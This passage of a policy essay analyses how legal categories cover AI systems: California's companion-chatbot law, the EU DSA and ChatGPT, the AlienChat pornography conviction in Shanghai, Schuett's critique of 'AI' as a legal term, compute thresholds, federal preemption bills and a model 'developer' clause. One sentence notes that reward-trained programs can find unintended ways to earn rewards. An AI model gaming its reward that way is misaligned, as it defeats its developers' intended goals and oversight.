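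The law probably covers a general assistant, even though it is not called a companion and its maker may advertise it for writing reports and fixing code. The definition depends on what the system is "capable" of, and an assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks the next day how she is feeling can meet a social need. The first exclusion applies to a bot used "only" for the listed purposes, so it does not cover an assistant that millions of people also talk to about their problems.

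A company could argue that lawmakers had dedicated companion apps in mind, and that "used only" should refer to the use the company offers. This resembles the argument about intended purpose under the EU AI Act. It is stronger for an assistant that a bank gives its staff to summarise documents, even if an employee occasionally confides in it, than for a consumer product with a long memory and a choice of personalities. An assistant that forgets everything after each session is harder to place, because the law could be read as requiring a lasting relationship or as giving one only as an example.

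The duties are modest, so covering general assistants does little harm. An operator must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. It must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably believe otherwise. It must also, by default, remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. The reminder might annoy a pupil using an assistant for homework, but that is a minor drawback if the same rule covers conversations about self-harm. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

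The table applies the British, European and Californian laws to such a conversation, assuming the chatbot does not search or generate pornography during it.

| Product | UK in December 2026 | EU's strictest DSA tier from January 2027 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that answers from its model alone, with 4 million EU users | No duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Character that another user published in a shared library, with 4 million EU users | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
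| ChatGPT | Conversation not covered, though search is | Search covered, conversation unsettled | Probably covered |
| A shop's customer-service bot that answers from its model alone | No duties | Not covered | Exempt |

California's companion chatbot category fits this danger best, but it would have done little about the Grok images. Its limits on sexual images protect minors who use the chatbots, whereas most victims of a deepfake never used the program that made it.

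### AlienChat and the makers of the application

SB 243 puts its duties on the operator that offers the chatbot to the public rather than the company that trained the model. A Shanghai court made a similar distinction in the AlienChat case, although it was applying criminal law.

Two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, launched AlienChat in 2023 as an emotional companionship app. By the time police detained them in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, and 24,000 subscribers had paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to ComplexDiscovery. In September 2025 a court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing pornographic material for profit.

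Sun and colleagues recount that the court blamed the app's developers, not the underlying model, because of what the developers had built around it. The model came from overseas, according to *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026), which appears to describe the same app.

China Daily reports a second reason, that the developers had not checked whether the app's output was legal and had taken no measures to prevent pornography. This reason does not depend on how their instructions affected the model. A company that runs a chat service can filter the replies even if it had no part in training the model.

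The difference matters on appeal. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the case on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to obtain expert opinions on technical questions, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The appeal was still pending in April. A useful test would send the same 1,000 user messages to the model with and without AlienChat's instructions. If the model wrote 400 explicit replies with the instructions and only 20 without them, the developers caused most of the explicit content. If it wrote 380 without them, the instructions made little difference, and the conviction would have to rest mainly on the developers' failure to filter.

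That failure may justify a penalty, but it is less obviously the "production" of pornography. The offence is easiest to apply to someone who makes a film or writes a book and sells it. With a chatbot, the user asks for a scene, the model writes it, and the app's developer sets the conditions. The conversations were also private, but Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer quoted by China Daily, answers that the platforms behind them are public and can spread such material on a far larger scale than traditional pornography.

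In Britain, a similar app might have no duties. Ofcom's 2024 letter describes the pornography rules as applying to images, video and audio, so an app that writes sexual text for one adult at a time appears to fall outside them.

China has since introduced rules specifically for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that they ban content that could manipulate users' feelings and lead them into questionable decisions, or provoke extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services in response. One 24-year-old user told Fortune it was "like we were forced to be separated by our parents".

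### Stretching an old category or waiting for a new one

The best argument for stretching an old category is that it is faster than writing a new one. The DSA came into force two weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its drafters could not have had the product in mind, but the Commission could still use it without new legislation. Britain chose to write a new category after the Grok episode, and its regulations will arrive in 2027 at the earliest. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on Verfassungsblog, also argues that excluding ChatGPT because it writes answers instead of listing links would put form above function.

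The same article acknowledges that compliance is expensive, citing estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform, and warns that such costs may protect established companies from new competitors. Some of the money would go to duties that suit a traditional search engine better than a chatbot that people confide in. A new category lets lawmakers choose duties for the actual danger, as California did with its protocol for users at risk of suicide, which no interpretation of "search engine" would have produced.

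Old categories can also give companies an incentive to remove useful features. A small British chatbot company can avoid the Online Safety Act by removing web search and sharing, even though search could help its chatbot find a local crisis service. Stretching the definition of search to cover every conversation would remove this incentive, but it would leave companies unsure what else the word might cover. Ofcom was right not to stretch it to cover standalone Grok, because an image that a model generates without looking anything up is not a search result in any ordinary sense.

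A legal category made specifically for these systems can also fit badly. China's rules appear to have led large companies to withdraw companions that some adults valued, and it is already arguable whether California's definition covers the most popular assistants. Waiting for lawmakers to create a new category therefore does not guarantee a better fit, and users go without protection in the meantime.

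How far regulators and courts stretch a legal category to cover a chatbot should depend on the consequences of classifying it wrongly. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a search engine, OpenAI will have spent money on risk assessments that may have been worth doing anyway. The consequences are more serious in the AlienChat case, where two people will have been convicted of a crime they did not commit if the appeal court in Shanghai decides that the developers did not produce pornography. On this view, the Commission's decision is reasonable, at least for the search function, but criminal courts should require a much closer fit between the conduct and the legal category.

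Extending an old legal category to cover chatbots need not delay creating a new one. The Commission can supervise ChatGPT's search function while lawmakers consider rules for private conversations. British ministers could also have moved in stages, first addressing illegal images from one-to-one generators, where the harm was already clear, and then consulting on voice tools and agents.

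## How to draft categories that follow risk

A new legal category is worth waiting for only if it fits the danger better than the old one. That depends partly on where drafters start. If they start with a label such as "AI system" or "search service", they may learn which harms it covers only once companies begin to argue about it. They can work from the harm towards the label instead:

1. Name the harm and the people who suffer it.
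2. Find out who can prevent it, and when.
3. Choose a trigger that this person can check before then.
4. Test the wording on hard examples.
5. Decide who will revise it, how often and on what evidence.

Each step depends on the ones before it. The hypothetical parliament skipped the second step when it gave testing duties to whoever trained a model, so the duties fell to a company that had never seen the bank's applicants.

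A trigger should also be hard to change without changing the risk. New York City's test for hiring tools doesn't meet this standard, because an employer can quickly lower the weight it gives a tool's score, perhaps without changing who gets an interview.

The hard examples should include a harmful program that looks too simple to regulate, such as Robodebt's division by 26, and a sophisticated one that does no harm, such as a chess program that taught itself to play. Drafters would learn less from ChatGPT and a toaster, because almost any definition of AI classifies both correctly.

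### Schuett's case against "AI" as a legal term

Schuett argues that regulations should not use the term "AI" to define what they cover. A legal definition should be precise, practicable, and neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. Schuett adds that it should be understandable to people without expert knowledge and flexible enough to survive technical progress. Flexibility is the only one of these requirements that existing definitions of AI clearly meet. The term covers programs that play games, predict protein structures and diagnose eye diseases, and these need different rules.

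Schuett proposes that lawmakers instead name the causes of the particular risk, which can be a technique (how developers made the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). He scores each approach against the six requirements and acknowledges that the scores are subjective.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
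| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No single cause is enough, so Schuett recommends combining several. One example is a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means that a program learns from labelled examples. Each condition excludes some harmless systems from the law but can also exclude dangerous ones. A police force that bought a face-matching program trained by another method would have no duties under this law, even though a wrongful arrest would do the same harm.

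A technique belongs in a definition only if it causes the harm. Reinforcement learning sometimes does, because a program that learns from rewards can find unintended ways to earn them. Discrimination in hiring isn't tied to one technique. A logistic regression fitted to past hires, for example, can learn an employer's old prejudices from the data. Schuett expects recruiting software built on simple statistics to carry different risks from software that uses supervised learning, but logistic regression belongs to both categories.

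Schuett called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell", because lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered. That was fair at the time, but lawmakers later deleted the list of techniques, and the general definition of an AI system now determines whether a bank has any high-risk duties for its regression model.

### Are risk-based terms harder to apply?

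One objection to drafting categories around risk is that a company can recognise AI more easily than it can judge risk. Another is that courts often interpret vague words, so they could define "AI" case by case. Schuett answers that some words are much vaguer than others, and that leaving the definition to judges gives them the problem the legislature failed to solve.

Schuett's terms also don't require a company to estimate risk. A company can tell whether its program recognises faces without knowing how often the program will cause a wrongful arrest. The legislature judges the risk when it chooses the term.

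The EU and US cases only partly support this answer. Schuett's definition of supervised learning would have settled the banks' argument about regression, because past loans are labeled "repaid" or "defaulted". But uses can be hard to classify, as the German experts found when they tried to apply the draft AI Act.

Some capabilities are even harder to define. Schuett suggests that many are binary, since a machine either can or cannot manipulate its physical surroundings. But hacking skill is a matter of degree, and a system's measured skill depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Another suggested capability is making decisions without human involvement, but an employer could avoid a rule based on it by having a recruiter glance at each result. Schuett also recommends using SAE's levels to define autonomous driving. They are precise and familiar, but the level depends on what the manufacturer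 tells the driver to do.

Risk-based terms need interpretation, but "AI" is no easier to interpret. The advantage of risk-based terms is that disputes over their meaning are about something relevant. Borrowers are affected by whether a program evaluates them, but usually not by whether it "infers" its outputs.

Schuett leaves open who should have the duties, calling this a difficult question that deserves a separate paper. Better terms for the technology would therefore not have settled which company is responsible for a modified model or for a general assistant that screens job applicants.

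### Choosing a proxy

In April 2025 two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, commented on a draft report for California about regulating frontier models. The draft judged thresholds by how early a company can determine whether it is covered, whether anyone can measure the feature, and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended four more considerations:

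- how closely the proxy tracks the risk
- how hard it is to circumvent
- how clearly a company can predict that the law will apply
- whether the proxy stays accurate or is easy to update

They rate training compute highly on the first three, but lower on staying accurate. Their view on circumvention was reasonable for a company that trains one large model from start to finish. It looks optimistic for companies that retrain someone else's model. They also accept that modified and distilled models are a problem, and their solution depends on the duty. If separate reports on similar models would only duplicate paperwork, one report can cover them all. If a rule is meant to prevent a specific misuse, it may have to apply to every version.

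California's SB 53 has its own criteria for revising definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where this is consistent with the state law's purposes
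- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply
- how simple it is to determine this
- whether someone other than the developer can verify it

The last three criteria help companies and regulators apply the law. None of the five expressly addresses whether the definition tracks catastrophic risk or how easily a company could avoid falling under it. The department can still consider both, because its review must serve the purposes of the law.

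A bigger problem is the goal SB 53 sets for the review, which is to keep "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest models grow, this goal favors a higher threshold. But a model that can help make a nerve agent does not become safer when it falls behind the frontier, so the department could follow its instructions and recommend removing dangerous models from the law's scope.

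The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them with the senders' names. No comments or draft recommendations appear to be public yet. In August, California's official tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filed report.

### What each drafting device can do

Legislators can combine several devices to make up for an imperfect definition. Each has a characteristic weakness.

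| Device | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition with narrow duties | Including harmless software costs its owner little | A dangerous program that falls outside has no duties at all |
| Cheap filter, then a capability test | Regulators examine a few models closely | Nobody tests a dangerous model that the filter misses |
| Rebuttable presumption | A company can show that the general rule is wrong in its case | The result may depend on who can afford the evidence |
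| Official designation | Officials can add a product that no formula anticipated | They may act late, and only on products they know about |
| Duties that pass to whoever changes the risk | The company that made the change becomes responsible | It may not know this, or may be unable to test the system |
| Revision by a regulator | The definition can change quickly | Officials may extend or shrink the law beyond what legislators intended |
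| Revision by the legislature | Elected members decide who has duties | The definition may be out of date before they act |

A broad definition with narrow duties works well for harmless software such as spam filters. Drafters lose this advantage if they also try to narrow the definition, as the Commission did with the exclusions banks now rely on.

Arnold and Bernardo favour using compute as an initial filter and then testing capabilities. The compute threshold has to be low, because dangerous models that fall below it are never tested. Suppose the threshold catches 70% of dangerous models and testing identifies 90% of those. Together they find only 63% (0.7 × 0.9). A lower threshold that catches 95% would raise the total to about 86%. If it also caught 200 harmless models a year instead of 50, regulators would have to test 150 more harmless models each year.

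The effect of a presumption depends largely on whether the duties apply during a dispute. The EU presumes systemic risk above its compute threshold, and the duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's objection, so the provider gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. If the duties began only after a regulator proved its case, providers would benefit from delay. Under a presumption, though, a small company may comply unnecessarily because that is cheaper than hiring experts to show that its model is safe.

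Exemptions can also come later. Arnold and Bernardo suggest releasing a model from some duties if, after months of use, it has not materially contributed to a particular risk. This is sensible for common problems such as bad medical advice, but a few months without an incident are weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year would have about a 99% chance of not doing so in six months.

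Arnold and Bernardo also list groups that legislators might exempt altogether, including small businesses, open-source developers, and governments that provide a valuable service at little or no cost. They do not think these groups should always be exempt, and Robodebt and MiDAS support that caution, since an exemption for government services would have freed the agencies behind them from these duties. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest giving favoured groups some of the duties instead of none, which is safer. A benefits agency could skip the annual report but still have to test its program on old files.

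When officials designate a product, the company knows for certain that the rules apply and from what date. But the Commission took almost four years after launch to designate ChatGPT, a widely known product. Officials are much less likely to notice a small laboratory whose model has no customers.

Rules that transfer duties from one party to another, such as the EU's one-third rule for modified models, can fail because nobody notices the transfer, as may happen to the logistics company with its general assistant. Drafters could require the original supplier to list the changes that transfer responsibility and to provide the information needed for testing, even if the supplier has prohibited those changes.

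### Who should revise the definition

A version of California's SB 1047, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, would have had an agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Under SB 53, only the legislature can make such updates.

A compute threshold can become outdated in the time it takes to revise the law. Suppose the department bases its report on evidence from June 2026, the legislature acts in 2027, and the new definition applies from January 2028. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three or more each year. At a factor of three, a threshold that was right in June 2026 would be nearly six times too high when the definition took effect 19 months later.

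Arnold and Bernardo consider regular updating perhaps the most important part of an AI law, and they address three worries about letting officials make the updates. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will expand its own powers, and the agency may lack expertise. The remedies include reviews on fixed dates, a purpose clause that limits what an update can do, and a budget for outside experts. In one of their examples, updates could add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. California's instructions lack the second condition, which would let the law cover a dangerous model that is no longer near the frontier.

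Another drawback of letting a regulator revise definitions is that lobbyists will turn to the regulator. The European banks failed to get regression excluded from the AI Act itself but had more success with the Commission's guidelines. A legislature could let the regulator change a definition but keep the right to block the change within, say, three months. The regulator would also have to publish its evidence so that legislators could judge the change.

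### When a broad definition removes protection

A definition that works in one law can do damage in another. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) would also have protected "automated decision systems" from state regulation. It defined these as "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics ..." that issues a simplified output, such as a score, to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

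The House bill's definition closely resembles that of a hiring tool in New York City's Local Law 144. Reading the shared wording broadly gives more job applicants in New York the protection of a bias audit, but under the House bill it meant that people would lose more of the state laws that already protected them.

The civil-rights lawyer David Brody (2025) concluded in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the definition amounted to "any meaningful use of a computer". He noted that almost everything a computer does involves analysing data, that most outputs are simplified, and that an output can have a material influence without being decisive. On this reading, states could not have enforced civil laws on privacy, fraud or discrimination when a computer was involved.

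Brody was campaigning against the bill, and a court might have rejected the most extreme results. It seems very unlikely that judges would have stopped enforcing ordinary contracts because one party used a spreadsheet. But the concern was not limited to campaigners. The law firm Goodwin, in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), expected the definition to affect the oversight of finance, insurance, education and health care. Techdirt, in *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025), pointed out that it would accidentally block state laws on children's online safety that the bill's supporters favoured.

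The exceptions did not fix the definition. States could still enforce criminal penalties, but a civil law had to meet several conditions at once. Its primary purpose and effect had to be to help people adopt AI or remove legal obstacles to it, and it could not impose substantive requirements on AI unless federal law did too or the same requirements applied to comparable non-AI systems. A general ban on discrimination might meet the second condition but not the first, because its purpose is to prevent discrimination. As Brody noted, the drafters had joined the conditions with "and", and replacing it with "or" would have created a different loophole.

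The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection, but adds that pressure to centralise authority over AI remains.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a much narrower definition in June 2026, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes a three-year bar on state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The bar would leave in place generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

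The draft bill is worded slightly differently and would bar laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A state law on how companies offer chatbots to children might set safety requirements that companies can meet only by retraining the model. Such a law would arguably regulate development even though it targets deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* similarly notes that many state laws do not separate the two stages neatly.

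According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call cites, the draft would override California's law on publishing summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks. Watermarks are a good test of the distinction because a program adds them when someone uses it, but its developer may have to build in that ability before release.

The draft would also have barred some state laws without putting federal duties in their place. The bar covered state laws on developing any AI model, while the new federal duties covered only companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue. If a state required tests for small models that design viruses, the draft would have barred that law and left no federal duty to replace it. The three-year limit would have reduced the damage, but AI can change a lot in that time.

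Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, ties its bar on state laws more closely to the federal duties. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective. If a state set a lower compute threshold than Congress but required fewer audits, a court would have no obvious way to compare the two.

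### A "developer" clause rewritten

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" with enough compute. This definition relies on the term "foundation model", which the law defines as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Defining developers by who trains the model is a reasonable starting point for a law about catastrophic risk, because the company that trains such a model can test it before anyone else has it.

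Suppose another state drafts a bill against software that wrongly takes people's money or benefits, and borrows the idea that the developer is whoever trained the model. The bill defines a developer as "a person who trains an AI model used to make or calculate payments". Under this definition, a spreadsheet or a set of rules that a benefits agency wrote by hand has no developer, because nobody trained it. If an AI agent pays bills, the duty falls on the company that trained its model, which doesn't know which bank account the agent can use.

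Working through the five steps gives a different clause. The harm is that people lose money or benefits to which they are entitled. The people who can prevent it are those who choose the software's rule or model and those who give it access to payments. Before using the software, they can check whether it is able to change what someone else receives, owes or owns. The clause could read:

> A developer is anyone who, in business or public administration, (a) chooses or changes the rule or model that software uses to determine what another person receives, owes or owns; (b) connects software to an account or database that lets the software change those amounts; or (c) further trains a model and supplies it to others for either purpose.

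A developer would have to test the software on past cases with known answers before its first use and after every significant change. The developer would also need a way to reverse mistakes. These duties are light because the clause is broad.

| Example | Who is the developer? | What the clause still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Nobody, if it totals a sales team's figures; the landlord, if it divides a heating bill among tenants | It covers a landlord with six flats |
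| Rule-based benefits system | The agency that chose the rule | The agency selects its own test cases |
| Heavily retrained open model | The company that retrained it, but only if it supplies the model for payments | It misses a coding model that a customer later connects to payments |
| Agent with payment access | Whoever connected the agent to the account | It misses losses that the agent causes without changing an amount |

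The landlord's duty is mildly over-inclusive. Checking the formula against last year's bills might take ten minutes, and an error would cost the tenants money. If the law imposed more duties, it would need to exempt small landlords.

The clause works best for the benefits system. It covers Robodebt whether or not dividing by 26 counts as AI, and testing on the file of the casual worker at the packing plant would have revealed the problem immediately. A contractor who only programmed the agency's formula would not be a developer. But an agency determined to keep its scheme could test it only on people with steady incomes, for whom averaging gives the right answer, so an outside auditor would have to choose the files.

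The retrained model is the hardest of the four. Suppose a startup downloads an open model, triples its training compute and sells the result as a coding assistant. An accountancy firm then uses the assistant to run its clients' payroll. The firm is a developer under part (b). It can test the assistant on old payslips, but it can't find out why the assistant sometimes adds a false deduction, because only the startup has the training data.

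Deleting "for either purpose" from part (c) would extend it to the startup, along with everyone who supplies a model fine-tuned to write recipes. The clause would also not address the risk if the retrained model were unusually good at hacking. That risk needs a separate definition with a compute or capability test, in line with Arnold and Bernardo's advice to use different criteria for different risks.

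For the agent, the clause depends on what the agent is permitted to do instead of on training. Schuett draws a similar line between an assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. If a bookshop connects an agent to its bank account to pay suppliers, the bookshop becomes a developer, even though the model hasn't changed. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, testing it on 200 old ones would have an 87% chance of revealing at least one mistake. But old invoices are unlikely to include one that a fraudster wrote to fool a program.

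The agent might also email a supplier and cancel an order that the bookshop had promised to place. The supplier would lose a sale even though the agent hadn't touched anyone's account. A revision clause could let the regulator extend part (b) to orders and appointments after incidents like this. A purpose clause would limit such extensions to software that can cause an identifiable person a serious loss, which would exclude the calendar assistant that reschedules a staff meeting.
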